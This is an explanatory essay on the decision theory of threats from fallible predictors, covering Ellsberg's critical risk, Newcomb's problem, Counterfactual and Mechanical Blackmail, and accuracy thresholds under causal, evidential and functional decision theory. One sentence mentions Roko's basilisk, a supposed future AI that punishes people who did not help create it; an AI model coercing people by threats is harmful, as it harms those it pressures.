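# Threats from imperfect predictors: how accuracy and the size of the punishment decide whether to comply

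## What a threat based on prediction is

A threat is a statement that harm will follow unless someone gives the threatener what he wants. Some threats also depend on a prediction of how the target will respond. A blackmailer might study a target's record, character or (if the target is a computer program) source code, and send a demand only if the target looks likely to pay. Another threatener might punish people because he expects them to refuse, without waiting for them to do so. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen, includes a few puzzles about such cases. They usually assume a predictor that never errs, but real predictors do. Whether it is better to give in then depends on how often the predictor errs and in which direction, and on how much worse the punishment is than giving in.

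A threat can be difficult to distinguish from a hard bargain, because in both one side gives the other something to avoid a worse outcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work and how to prevent them, distinguishes extortion from trade using a default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own ends. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, while extortion threatens to leave the victim worse off, and carrying out the threat usually harms the threatener too. The distinction is vague, and a law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency could count as either. This vagueness matters little for calculating whether to comply, which requires only the victim's possible losses and their probabilities.

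### Ordinary threats and the critical risk

In December 1958 an elderly woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had acid in a glass and two men in the bank, and that she would throw the acid in his face unless he filled a bag with fives, tens and twenties. He gave her $3,420. Outside, she dropped the bag and ran away when somebody tried to return it. Casselman's *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion* retells the story from public lectures on coercion that Ellsberg gave in Boston in March 1959. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, was then a young economist studying how people respond to threats.

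*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), the printed version of one of those lectures, gives each side two moves. The victim either complies by giving the threatener what he demands or resists by refusing, and the threatener either accepts or punishes. Complying means losing an amount c. If the victim resists, the loss is h, the size of the punishment, when the threatener punishes, and nothing when he accepts.

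Let q be the probability of punishment after a refusal. Resisting then costs q × h on average, while complying costs c for certain, so complying is the cheaper course when

q × h > c, that is, when q > c/h.

Write r for the punishment ratio, h divided by c, and the condition becomes q > 1/r. Ellsberg's name for this threshold is the critical risk. Casselman illustrates it with a damage of 0 for resisting successfully, 20 for complying and 100 for resisting and suffering the punishment, so that r is 5 and the critical risk is 1/5. (One sentence of his column ranks complying as less damaging than successful resistance. His own numbers have it the other way round, and they are right.)

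Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, also applied the term "critical risk" to a Soviet leadership choosing between launching a nuclear attack and waiting. The critical risk is the probability of an American attack at which the Soviets would be indifferent between the two. Waiting is the gamble, as refusing was for the teller, and striking first carries a known loss. The critical risk is again c/h, where c is now the loss from striking first and h is the loss from waiting and being struck first, both measured against peace. Ellsberg wanted this number kept high, because a government with a low critical risk might attack on an ambiguous warning, which any warning system produces from time to time. Similarly, the larger a blackmailer's punishment is relative to the demand, the weaker the evidence needed to make paying the victim's better bet.

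*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a simpler example. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Here r is 10, so Bob should pay if he thinks the chance that she would press the button is above one in ten. But c can differ from the sum demanded. If paying Alice would encourage others to threaten Bob too, c should include those later losses, which could be much larger than $1,000. Including them lowers r and raises the critical risk.

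With predictors, it also matters that a dishonest threatener may take the money and do the harm anyway. If the probability of punishment after complying is s, the average loss is c + s × h from complying and still q × h from resisting, so complying is better only if (q − s) × h > c. The victim should therefore consider how much paying reduces the chance of harm. If the punishment is certain to come either way, the victim has no reason to pay, however terrible the punishment is.

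Most of the practical difficulty lies in q. Unlike a promise, a threat has to be carried out when it fails, and by then the threatener may have nothing left to gain from doing so. Once Bob has refused, carrying out the threat would cost Alice $500 and get her nothing. Ellsberg thought this made threats inherently implausible, and he listed four ways around it, all of which raise the victim's estimate of q. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that he loses by backing down, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or either appear or actually be irrational.

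### Adding a predictor

Ellsberg's calculation starts after the victim has received the threat. It leaves out the possibility that the threatener made the threat, or settled the punishment in advance, based on what they expected the victim to do.

Newcomb's problem, the best-known problem about acting under someone else's prediction, involves no threat. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first analysed it in print in 1969. An open box holds $1,000, and a closed box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the closed one. A predictor with an excellent record has already put the million in the closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, or left it empty if it expected the player to take both. The player knows these rules but not the prediction. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 39.0% chose both boxes and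 31.2% chose only the closed one.

Newcomb's problem involves the same kinds of losses as a threat, although nobody makes a demand. Taking only the closed box means giving up a sure $1,000, which is the cost of complying. Taking both boxes is resistance, and finding the closed box empty is the punishment. This is the first of two running examples, with c = $1,000, h = $1,000,000 and a ratio r = h/c of 1,000. The same two sums appear in Mechanical Blackmail, a puzzle in which a computer program carries out the threat. Under an ordinary threat with this ratio, the victim should pay if the chance of being punished for refusing is above one in a thousand. A separate calculation is needed to find how accurate Newcomb's predictor must be for taking one box to do better on average than taking both.

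A predictor can make two kinds of error, so describing its accuracy can take two numbers. The missed resister rate, a, is the probability that the predictor expects compliance from someone who would resist. The missed complier rate, b, is the probability that it expects resistance from someone who would comply. When the two rates are equal, one number is enough. This is the accuracy, p, which is the probability that the forecast is right, and a and b are both 1 − p.

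When a and b differ, an overall accuracy figure can hide most of what the victim wants to know. Suppose that out of a hundred people, ninety would comply with a certain demand and ten would resist. A forecaster who predicts that everybody will comply is right 90% of the time, though he has no skill and misjudges every resister (a = 1, b = 0). A second forecaster misjudges one person in ten in each group (a = b = 0.1). She is right about eighty-one compliers and nine resisters, so she is also 90% accurate. A resister who relies on the predictor to recognise her is safe nine times out of ten with the second forecaster and never with the first.

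These rates give the chance of a mistaken forecast, given what a person would do. The share of people who pay among those the forecaster expected to pay is a different quantity and is not p. That share matters a great deal to a threatener, and for the second forecaster it is 81 out of 82.

### Two uses of a forecast

Threateners can act on a forecast in two ways. In a threat to predicted compliers, the threatener makes his demand only if he expects the victim to give in, and leaves everyone else alone. In a punishment of predicted resisters, he imposes the harm if he expects the victim to refuse, whatever the victim then does. Newcomb's problem has the second structure, since a player who takes only the closed box may still find it empty and get neither the million nor the $1,000 he gave up.

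The table gives the victim's loss in every combination, assuming that the threatener always carries out the threat if the victim refuses.

| The victim would | The predictor expects the victim to | Loss under a threat to predicted compliers | Loss under a punishment of predicted resisters |
|---|---|---|---|
| comply | comply | c | c |
| comply | resist | 0 | c + h |
| resist | resist | 0 | h |
| resist | comply | h | 0 |

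Both structures start from the same four pairings of person and forecast, but the errors hurt different people in each. When the threatener targets only predicted compliers, the dangerous error is predicting that a resister will comply. She receives the demand, refuses it and suffers the harm. A complier mistaken for a resister benefits, because he would have paid but receives no demand. The threatener loses from both errors. He misses the complier's payment, and he gets a refusal from the resister, perhaps along with the expense of carrying out the threat.

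When the threat is to punish people who are predicted to resist, prediction errors instead help resisters and hurt compliers. A resister who is wrongly predicted to comply keeps her money and escapes punishment, while a complier who is wrongly predicted to resist pays and is punished anyway, which is the worst outcome in the table.

Suppose the unskilled forecaster, who expects all of the hundred people above to comply, works for a blackmailer who threatens only predicted compliers. All ten resisters receive the threat and come to harm. If the same forecaster works for someone who punishes predicted resisters instead, no one comes to harm. The second forecaster, whose errors are spread evenly, exposes only one resister to harm when she works for the blackmailer. When predicted resisters are punished, her predictions lead to the punishment of nine of the ten resisters, and also of nine of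 the ninety compliers even though they complied.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* does not settle whether better prediction on both sides helps the threatener or the victim, even when the two agents can read each other's source code. The question is hard partly because the effect of better prediction depends on what the prediction triggers. In the first structure, fewer errors protect people who resist, while in the second they protect people who comply.

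### Three decision theories

The table gives losses for each kind of person, but it doesn't show how someone already in the situation should choose. The main decision theories differ on that choice.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best expected causal effects. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a standard way to make this precise: draw a graph of what causes what, cut the arrows that lead into the agent's act, set the act directly, and work out its effects. In Newcomb's problem, the closed box is already full or empty, so a follower of CDT takes both boxes, which yields $1,000 more than taking only the closed box in either case.

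Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news to learn of. The agent compares the outcome it expects given that it complies with the outcome it expects given that it resists, and picks the act with the better one, whether or not the act causes the outcome. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor is good, taking only one box is strong evidence that the box contains the large prize, so an agent following EDT takes one.

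Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that gives the best result wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who has modelled the player has in effect already worked through the player's reasoning. According to FDT, the player is choosing for the model too, and so takes one box. Soares and Fallenstein present the core of the idea under the name of an older theory, updateless decision theory. They illustrate it with two identical programs playing a game in which each must cooperate or betray the other. Both will make the same choice, so each should cooperate. Soares and Fallenstein also admit that nobody had yet given a satisfactory formal account of what would follow if an algorithm produced a different output from its actual one.

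In updateless decision theory, an agent chooses a policy, which is a rule that covers every situation in advance. The agent judges the policy by its average result before knowing whether a threat will arrive. Someone who decides ahead of time to refuse all blackmail is choosing a policy, while someone who starts comparing losses only after opening the blackmailer's letter is choosing an act.

### Counterfactual Blackmail

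The second running example comes from Soares and Fallenstein, who designed it as a case where the best act differs from the best policy. An artificial agent has become very rich by trading on the stock market. An AI researcher, known for her honesty and for her skill at predicting how AI systems behave in simple thought experiments, gets the agent's source code. For simplicity, she is a perfect predictor once she has the code.

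She has written a computer virus that would cause a massive market crash and cost both her and the agent at least $150 million. After she deploys it, the virus lies dormant for a day, then activates unless the agent has paid $100 million. If she deploys it, she sends the agent proof and demands the money. She is very averse to risk, and the crash would ruin her too, so she will deploy the virus only once she is quite sure that the agent will pay.

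Using the stated minimum, c = $100 million and h = $150 million, so r = 1.5. Ellsberg's critical risk at that ratio is two in three. The risk from the virus is higher than that, because the researcher has used the first of Ellsberg's four techniques and bound herself. Once the virus is out, punishment after a refusal is certain.

An agent that follows CDT therefore pays, because its decision can't undo the deployment and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher deploys the virus because she can see from the source code that the agent will reason this way. An agent that would refuse never sees the message, so a policy of refusing costs nothing, while a policy of paying costs $100 million.

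Soares and Fallenstein point out that CDT also favours building an agent that refuses, and that a CDT agent would pay for a way to commit itself to refusing before anyone stole its code. It favours meeting the demand only after the message has arrived. Soares and Fallenstein instead want the agent to pick the best policy first and apply it to whatever it observes, so that it refuses even when it has proof of the virus. They admit that this looks perverse, but argue that the researcher is forecasting what the agent would do on seeing such a message, so the agent should act as if it cannot tell whether it is looking at the real virus or is only part of her prediction.

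Much of the appeal of refusing here comes from the perfect predictor. When the researcher predicts perfectly, a and b are both zero, and a refusing agent can never face a live virus. An equally cautious but fallible researcher would probably try to keep a low, though she could not get it to zero, and accept a higher b, since a missed resister costs her $150 million and a missed complier costs her only a payment. Soares and Fallenstein say that problems of this kind do not need a perfect predictor, and give the example of programmers who can predict with 90% accuracy whether their own system will cooperate with them. But they work through the blackmail case only for a perfect predictor. If the researcher misreads one refusing agent in ten, then one in ten gets the message, still refuses and loses $150 million.

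## Threats sent only to people predicted to pay

An agent that refuses to pay has a one-in-ten chance of losing $150 million, an average cost of $15 million. If the researcher misreads payers as often as refusers, she sends her demand to nine payers in ten, and a policy of paying costs $90 million on average. Refusing is clearly better here, but the punishment in Counterfactual Blackmail is only one and a half times the payment. If it were a thousand times the payment and the researcher were still right nine times in ten, refusing would cost over a hundred times as much on average as paying.

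### Mechanical Blackmail

Mechanical Blackmail has a ratio of that size. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares adapted it from Soares and Fallenstein's puzzle when they set out functional decision theory. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a computer program that sends the victim a letter and then publishes the information on the internet unless he wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once she runs the program, she can't stop it.

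She would like the $1,000 but doesn't want to risk incriminating herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay when he gets the letter. In the basic version, her predictions are always right. Should a victim who gets the letter wire the money?

As with the virus, punishment after a refusal is certain, so q is 1. The blackmailer has an even stronger reason to be selective than the researcher had, because she gains only $1,000 if her target pays but loses $1,000,000 if the target refuses.

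An agent that follows CDT pays, just as it does once the virus is out. An agent that follows EDT also pays. The program is already running, so both see a choice between losing $1,000 by paying and losing $1,000,000 by refusing.

An agent that follows FDT refuses to pay. It compares two hypothetical worlds. In one, its decision procedure responds to such letters by paying, so the blackmailer almost certainly runs the program and the agent loses $1,000. In the other, its procedure responds by refusing, so the agent would lose $1,000,000 if the letter came, but the letter almost certainly never comes. The agent prefers the second world even with the letter in hand, because it treats the letter's arrival as depending on the response it is now choosing.

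Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed the paper for a journal, describes its guiding idea as judging how rational a pattern of behaviour is by how good it is for the agent. Defenders of CDT reject that standard for someone who has already received the letter. Using it to decide in advance what kind of agent to be is much less controversial, and that question has a definite answer once the blackmailer's error rates are known.

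### The average cost of each policy

Suppose the blackmailer can be wrong about who will pay. She still threatens only the people she expects to pay, and we assume for now that she always carries out the threat if they refuse.

Someone with a policy of paying loses c whenever he receives a threat. He receives one unless the blackmailer mistakes him for a resister, which happens with probability b. His average loss is therefore (1 − b) × c.

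Someone who always refuses loses h whenever she is threatened. The blackmailer threatens her only after mistaking her for someone who would comply, which happens with probability a, so her average loss is a × h.

Paying is the better policy when a × h > (1 − b) × c. Dividing both sides by a × c gives

r > (1 − b)/a.

The right-hand side is a complier's chance of receiving the threat divided by a resister's. Suppose a blackmailer threatens 80% of compliers and 4% of resisters. Compliers are then 20 times as likely to be threatened, so complying is the better policy only if the punishment is more than 20 times as bad as complying.

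If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a is zero, and no finite punishment makes paying the better policy. If she has no predictive skill, she threatens compliers and resisters equally often, and the right-hand side is 1. Paying is then better whenever the punishment is worse than the payment. Ellsberg's calculation gives the same result for an ordinary threat when punishment is certain.

Most people will never meet such a blackmailer, but this doesn't change which policy is better. If the chance of meeting one is one in a million under either policy, both average losses are divided by a million, and the smaller one is still smaller. The chance would affect the comparison if a reputation for paying attracted more blackmailers.

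### How accurate the blackmailer has to be

When the two error rates are equal, (1 − b)/a becomes p/(1 − p), the odds that the prediction is right. Refusing is the better policy when those odds are greater than r. Since p/(1 − p) > r means the same as p > r × (1 − p), the condition can also be written as

p > r/(1 + r).

In Counterfactual Blackmail, r is 1.5, so the threshold is 1.5/2.5, or 0.6. At that accuracy, an agent that pays loses an average of 0.6 × $100 million and an agent that refuses loses an average of 0.4 × $150 million, so both lose $60 million. If the researcher is right only 55% of the time, paying is slightly better, with an average loss of $55 million against $67.5 million for refusing. A researcher who can predict an AI system from its source code would presumably be right more than 60% of the time, so Soares and Fallenstein's advice to refuse doesn't depend much on their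 assumption of a perfect predictor.

The advice in Mechanical Blackmail depends heavily on the blackmailer's accuracy. The punishment is 1,000 times the payment (r = 1,000), so refusing is better only if her accuracy is above 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. If she is right 99% of the time, she still threatens one resister in a hundred, so refusing costs $10,000 on average, while paying costs $990.

The table gives the threshold for several punishment ratios, including those in the bank teller's choice and Alice's threat to destroy Bob's money. These thresholds apply when the error rates are equal and refusal is always punished.

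| Punishment ratio (r) | Example | Accuracy above which refusing is the better policy | Error rate at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Counterfactual Blackmail | 0.600 | 2 in 5 |
| 5 | The bank teller | 0.833 | 1 in 6 |
| 10 | Alice and Bob | 0.909 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | | 0.990 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | Mechanical Blackmail | 0.999 | 1 in 1,001 |
| 1,000,000 | | 0.999999 | 1 in 1,000,001 |

The accuracy threshold is already above 90% when r is 10, so it can't rise much further. The effect of a larger punishment is easier to see in the error rate, which must be below 1/(1 + r) for refusal to be the better policy. If the punishment becomes ten times as large, the error rate must fall roughly tenfold to keep refusal the better policy.

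The result therefore depends on r, and the dollar amounts may not be the right way to calculate it. Losing $1,000,000 could bankrupt a person who would hardly notice losing $1,000. If he considers the larger loss 5,000 times as bad, then r is 5,000, and refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is right more than 99.98% of the time. Repeated demands lower r, because the blackmailer still has the incriminating information after a payment and could run her program again next year. If giving in once leads to five payments, c is $5,000, r is 200 and the threshold falls to about 99.5%.

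An agent following CDT would want to buy in advance a commitment to refuse, and the most it should pay is the difference between the two average losses. In Counterfactual Blackmail, that difference is the whole $100 million against a perfect predictor and $75 million against one who is right 90% of the time. In Mechanical Blackmail with a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, the commitment would raise the victim's average loss by $9,010.

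### Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible blackmailer

In a fallible version of their puzzle, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that the blackmailer wrongly predicts payment with probability 0.0009 and that a victim who would pay always gets the letter, so a is 0.0009 and b is zero. Paying costs $1,000 every time, while refusing costs an average of 0.0009 × $1,000,000, or $900.

An agent that follows FDT therefore refuses, even after it has received the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged it and that it will lose $1,000,000 to save $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because agents that refuse lose less on average. With these numbers the average difference is only $100, which makes the case for refusing much less comfortable than it is with a perfect predictor.

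Yudkowsky and Soares then give an error rate at which FDT switches to paying, which is 0.011% in the preprint. This doesn't fit their other numbers. At that rate, refusing would cost only $110 on average, so the case for refusing would be stronger than before. The two policies cost the same at an error rate of 0.1%. The intended figure was probably 0.11%, a probability of 0.0011, at which refusing costs $1,100 on average and paying is better by $100.

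The slip doesn't damage their argument, because FDT does recommend paying once the error rate is above 0.1%. An agent following FDT would pay a blackmailer who was 99% accurate, for the same reason that it would refuse one who was more than 99.9% accurate. The perfect-predictor version can give the mistaken impression that FDT means never giving in to blackmail.

### Why better prediction protects people who refuse

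As predictions improve, the blackmailer mistakes fewer resisters for compliers, so a resister's average loss falls towards zero. A complier's average loss rises, but never above c, because at worst he receives the demand every time and pays it.

In Mechanical Blackmail, raising the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 99.99% cuts the average cost of refusing from $10,000 to $100, while the average cost of paying rises only from $990 to $999.90.

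A resister wants the blackmailer to know that she won't pay, so she might refuse demands publicly or, if she is a computer program, let others read her source code. A complier would prefer to be hard to predict, or to pass for a resister. If compliers imitate resisters well, the blackmailer finds it harder to tell them apart, and a resister's public refusals protect her less.

The two kinds of error also differ in how much they matter. Refusing is the better policy when a is below (1 − b)/r. If the blackmailer overlooks half of all compliers, b is 0.5 and the limit on a is halved, which is a modest change for so many mistakes. In Mechanical Blackmail, the limit would fall from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000.

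A very cautious blackmailer might overlook half of all compliers but threaten only one resister in 10,000. In a population with equal numbers of each, her predictions are right about 75% of the time. Refusing her is the better policy, because it costs $100 on average and paying costs $500. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time about both groups, paying is better. A victim who knew only the two blackmailers' overall accuracy would probably refuse the more accurate one, even though paying that one is better.

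A blackmailer might plausibly threaten only people she is very sure will pay if carrying out the threat would ruin her too. The victim's best policy therefore depends on how sure the blackmailer needs to be before she sends a threat, as well as on how accurately she predicts.

In *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, Heighn responds to a critic of FDT who imagines a blackmailer who threatens one person a year and has a one-in-a-googol chance of picking someone who would refuse (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros). That chance is the share of refusers among the people he threatens, which is different from a. If the population has equal numbers of compliers and refusers, a complier is about a googol times as likely as a refuser to be threatened, so refusing is the better policy unless the punishment is more than about a googol times as bad as paying.

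### When the threat might be a bluff

The program in Mechanical Blackmail makes punishment certain after a refusal, but most blackmailers have no such program. If the probability of punishment after a refusal is q, a resister's average loss falls to a × q × h while a complier's stays the same. Paying is then the better policy when

q × r > (1 − b)/a,

and with equal error rates refusing is better when p > qr/(1 + qr). A doubtful threat therefore works like a certain threat of a smaller punishment. If the blackmailer in Mechanical Blackmail had only a 50% chance of going through with it, the threshold would fall from 99.9% to 99.8%. At a 10% chance it would be about 99%, and at 1% about 91%.

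Once a threat has arrived, paying is the better act if q is above 1/r, which is Ellsberg's critical risk. For paying to be the better policy, q must be above 1/r multiplied by (1 − b)/a. This policy threshold is the higher of the two whenever the blackmailer can tell compliers from resisters better than chance.

Suppose Alice threatens to destroy $10,000 of Bob's money unless he pays her $1,000, but makes the demand only if she predicts that he will pay. Her predictions are right 80% of the time, and if he refuses, there is a 25% chance that she carries out the threat. Once the demand has arrived, refusing costs Bob $2,500 on average, so paying $1,000 is cheaper. But a policy of refusing costs him 0.2 × 0.25 × $10,000, or $500, on average, while a policy of paying costs 0.8 × $1,000, or $800, so refusing is the cheaper policy. The critical risk, meaning the chance of punishment above which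 paying is cheaper, is 10% for the act and 40% for the policy, and Alice's 25% lies between them.

On either calculation, Bob should refuse if q is below 10% and pay if it is above 40%. Below 10%, he can decide without knowing how accurately Alice predicts. If Alice were right 95% of the time, the critical risk for the policy would be 190%, so a policy of refusing would be better even if she were certain to press the button.

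If the blackmailer also has a probability s of doing the harm after being paid, qr/(1 + sr) replaces r as the ratio. In Mechanical Blackmail, payment reliably stops the program, so s is zero. If the program instead had a 1% chance of publishing the information despite the payment, the ratio would fall from 1,000 to about 91, and the threshold from 99.9% to about 98.9%. Against a blackmailer who is right 99% of the time, paying would then cost $10,890 on average and refusing $10,000, so refusing would become the better policy.

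## Punishment of people predicted to resist

Suppose the researcher in Counterfactual Blackmail now demands $100 million from every agent whose source code she has, and sets off the crash for any agent she expects to refuse, even if it then pays. Her predictions are right 90% of the time for both agents that pay and agents that refuse. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million and has a 10% chance of losing another $150 million, for an average loss of $115 million. An agent with a policy of refusing has a 90% chance of losing $150 million, so it loses $135 million on average.

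Paying is now the better policy by $20 million. Refusing was better by $75 million when the same researcher threatened only the agents she expected to pay. The difference comes from how she uses her forecast, since the sums and her accuracy are the same in both cases.

### The accuracy that makes complying worthwhile

A complier always loses c. He also loses h if the predictor mistakes him for a resister, which happens with probability b, so his average loss is c + b × h. A resister keeps c but loses h unless the predictor mistakes her for a complier, so her average loss is (1 − a) × h. Complying is the better policy when (1 − a) × h > c + b × h, which rearranges to

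(1 − a − b) × h > c, or 1 − a − b > 1/r.

The left-hand side of the second version is a resister's chance of punishment minus a complier's. If a threatener punishes 80% of resisters and 4% of compliers, the gap is 76 percentage points, and complying is better if the loss from it is less than 76% of the loss from punishment. The same condition applied to an ordinary threat from a dishonest threatener, who may do the harm even after the victim complies. That condition was (q − s) × h > c, and here 1 − a replaces q and b replaces s.

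When the error rates are equal, 1 − a − b is 2p − 1, and the condition becomes

p > (1 + 1/r)/2.

In the altered version of Counterfactual Blackmail, the ratio r is 1.5 and the threshold accuracy is about 0.833. At that accuracy, both policies cost $125 million on average. If the researcher is right 80% of the time, paying costs an average of $130 million and refusing costs $120 million, so the agent should refuse. With Newcomb's ratio of 1,000, the threshold is only 0.5005, and at a ratio of a million it is 0.5000005. This is why so little accuracy can seem to be enough in Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it.

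For a given accuracy p, the same condition means that complying is worthwhile only if r is above 1/(2p − 1). If the predictor is right 90% of the time, the punishment must be more than 1.25 times as bad as complying. It must be more than twice as bad at 75% accuracy, five times at 60% and fifty times at 51%.

If r is 1 or less, no accuracy is high enough to make complying the better choice. Even with a perfect predictor, a complier loses c and a resister loses h, which is then no larger than c. Prediction errors make complying worse relative to resisting.

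The calculation so far assumes that the threatener punishes everyone he expects to resist. If he punishes only a fraction k of them, complying is better when k × r × (1 − a − b) > 1. Carrying out a thousandfold punishment one time in a hundred has the same effect on the decision as always carrying out a tenfold one, so the accuracy above which complying is better rises from 0.5005 to 0.55. If he carries it out one time in a thousand, k × r is 1 and complying is not better, however accurate he is.

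### Why errors in either direction weaken the threat equally

Each percentage point added to a lowers a resister's expected loss by 1% of h, because she is more likely to escape punishment. Each point added to b raises a complier's expected loss by the same amount, so either change reduces the advantage of complying equally. In Mechanical Blackmail, by contrast, a point added to a raises a resister's expected loss by 1% of h, while a point added to b lowers a complier's by only 1% of c, so mistakes about resisters matter a thousand times as much.

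Only the sum of the two error rates matters here, so a predictor who catches nearly every resister can still be a weak threat. Suppose a suspicious predictor recognises 99% of resisters but misjudges half of all compliers, while a lenient one misjudges only 1% of compliers but misses half of all resisters. For both, a + b is 0.51, and complying is the better policy only if r is above about 2.04. The suspicious predictor does far more harm to both compliers and resisters without giving anyone a stronger reason to comply.

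When a + b is 1, the predictor does no better than chance, and compliers are punished as often as resisters. This happens, for example, when a threatener expects everyone to resist and so punishes everyone. If the sum is above 1, compliers are punished more often than resisters, and a larger punishment strengthens the case for resisting.

Compliers now want the predictor to predict their behavior correctly. A complier might publish his record of giving in, or his source code if he is a program. Resisters want to pass for compliers, and the better they are at it, the less reason anyone has to comply.

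### Newcomb's problem as a threat

The best possible result in Newcomb's problem is $1,001,000, which a player gets by taking both boxes when the predictor expected him to take one. If we count every other result as a loss from that sum, the losses are the same as under a threat to punish people predicted to resist.

| The player takes | The predictor expected | Winnings | Loss from the best result |
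|---|---|---|---|
| one box | one box | $1,000,000 | $1,000 (c) |
| one box | both boxes | $0 | $1,001,000 (c + h) |
| both boxes | both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000,000 (h) |
| both boxes | one box | $1,001,000 | $0 |

Subtracting the same sum from every result doesn't change which policy has the better average. At 90% accuracy, compliers, who take one box, win $900,000 on average, and resisters, who take both, win $101,000. Measured as losses from the maximum prize of $1,001,000, compliers lose $101,000 on average and resisters lose $900,000. The difference is $799,000 either way. Calling an empty box a punishment rather than a missed prize may change how a player feels, but it doesn't change the threshold.

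In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis (1979) calculates how reliable the prediction has to be. Lewis averages two numbers, the player's confidence that the prediction is right if the player takes the thousand and the same confidence if the player declines it. In the notation used here, one-boxing has the higher expected value when this average is above (1 + 1/r)/2, which is again 0.5005. Lewis's own r is the inverse, the thousand divided by the million. The average equals 1 − (a + b)/2, so the condition also covers unequal error rates.

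Lewis added that the threshold would be slightly higher if people value additional money less as they get richer. If a player considers the million only 200 times as good as the thousand, the threshold is 0.5025. This adjustment raises the threshold because the player is comparing gains, whereas the adjustment for a victim whom a large loss would bankrupt lowers it.

Lewis used the low threshold in an argument about the prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. In his version, each player may take a thousand dollars, and each gets a million only if the other declines the thousand. If a player thinks the other is even slightly more likely than chance to choose as he does, the other's choice serves as the prediction. Lewis himself would take the thousand however reliable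 the prediction was. He thought that two ideas of rational choice begin to disagree at a reliability of 0.5005, but not that anyone should change their choice there.

### The accuracies philosophers have assumed

Philosophers have usually assumed a much better predictor than the threshold requires. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) collects the accuracies they assumed. Gallow, Arntzenius and Ahmed each used 90%, and Ahmed and Price used 95%. Nozick wanted a predictor almost certain to be right, and he presumed that everybody would take both boxes if its accuracy were only 60%.

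When the predictor is 60% accurate, people who take one box win $600,000 on average and people who take both win $401,000. Neal thinks that many people would take one box on those terms, though he and Nozick are both guessing about what people would do. The averages clearly favour one box even at 51% accuracy, where they are $510,000 for one box and $491,000 for both. Neal points out that Ahmed and Price's case for one-boxing, that it has the better average return, therefore applies at 51% as well as at the 95% they use.

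If the predictor is right about 90% of people, a player may suspect that some unusual trait puts her among the other 10%. This is harder to believe when the predictor is right 99.99% of the time. Neal therefore requires that, given the choice she makes, nothing the player knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

A good deal of such doubt can be harmless in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a player thinks there is a 50% chance that the predictor can only guess about people like her, and that otherwise it is right 90% of the time. The accuracy that matters to her is then 0.7, still far above the threshold of 0.5005. In the altered Counterfactual Blackmail, the threshold is 0.833, so the same doubt would make refusing the better policy for an agent.

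Another difficulty is that "highly accurate" might mean only that most predictions turn out right. According to Neal, Isaac Levi read Newcomb's problem this way in 1975 and concluded that it had no definite solution. Levi's worry is justified if the player knows only the overall accuracy. The two forecasters described earlier are both right 90% of the time. The one who expects everybody to comply gives no one a reason to do so, but with the one who misjudges a tenth of each group, complying is better whenever r is above 1.25. Neal, like most writers on the problem, avoids the difficulty by stating the accuracy separately for people who take one box and people who take both.

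Some versions of Newcomb's problem make the large prize only 100 or 10 times the small one, perhaps so that the value of the money is closer to proportional to the amount. Neal notes that even at a ratio of 10, EDT favours taking one box at any accuracy above 0.55. Neal would take both boxes at these accuracies unless the predictor simulates the player's thoughts.

### A program that switches at 0.55

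Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, tested an infra-Bayesian computer agent on a Newcomb problem with a ratio of 10. Such an agent can consider several hypotheses without giving them probabilities, and it picks the policy with the best expected result under that policy's least favourable hypothesis.

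The transparent box always held $1, and the opaque box held $10 if the predictor expected one-boxing and nothing otherwise. Taking only the opaque box paid $10 after a prediction of one-boxing and $0 after a prediction of two-boxing. Taking both boxes paid $11 and $1, respectively.

The agent could also choose at random, so its policy was a probability x of taking one box. The predictor read this policy and predicted one-boxing with probability x × (2p − 1) + (1 − p), where p is its accuracy. A perfect predictor therefore predicted one-boxing exactly as often as the agent did it, and a predictor with an accuracy of 0.5 predicted it half the time, whatever the agent's policy. From these rules, the agent's average winnings are

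10 × (1 − p) + 1 + x × [10 × (2p − 1) − 1].

The term in square brackets is positive when p is above 0.55, so the agent does best by always taking one box. Below 0.55 the term is negative, and the agent should always take both. At 0.55 it is zero, and every policy wins $5.50 on average. The formula (1 + 1/r)/2 gives the same threshold when r is 10. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took both boxes below 0.55 and one box above it.

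The agent comes from research on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards, but it had nothing to learn in this test because Aryal and colleagues gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance. The result shows that the agent calculates the best policy correctly, but not that it could learn a predictor's accuracy from experience. The worst-case rule made no difference because the agent had an exact model of its environment and therefore only one hypothesis to consider. The agent took one box because that model made the prediction depend on its policy.

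### Wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals

Economists who study crime use the same formula for legal punishment. Complying means obeying the law, c is the gain a person gives up by obeying, and h is the penalty. The missed resister rate is the rate of wrongful acquittal, and the missed complier rate is the rate of wrongful conviction.

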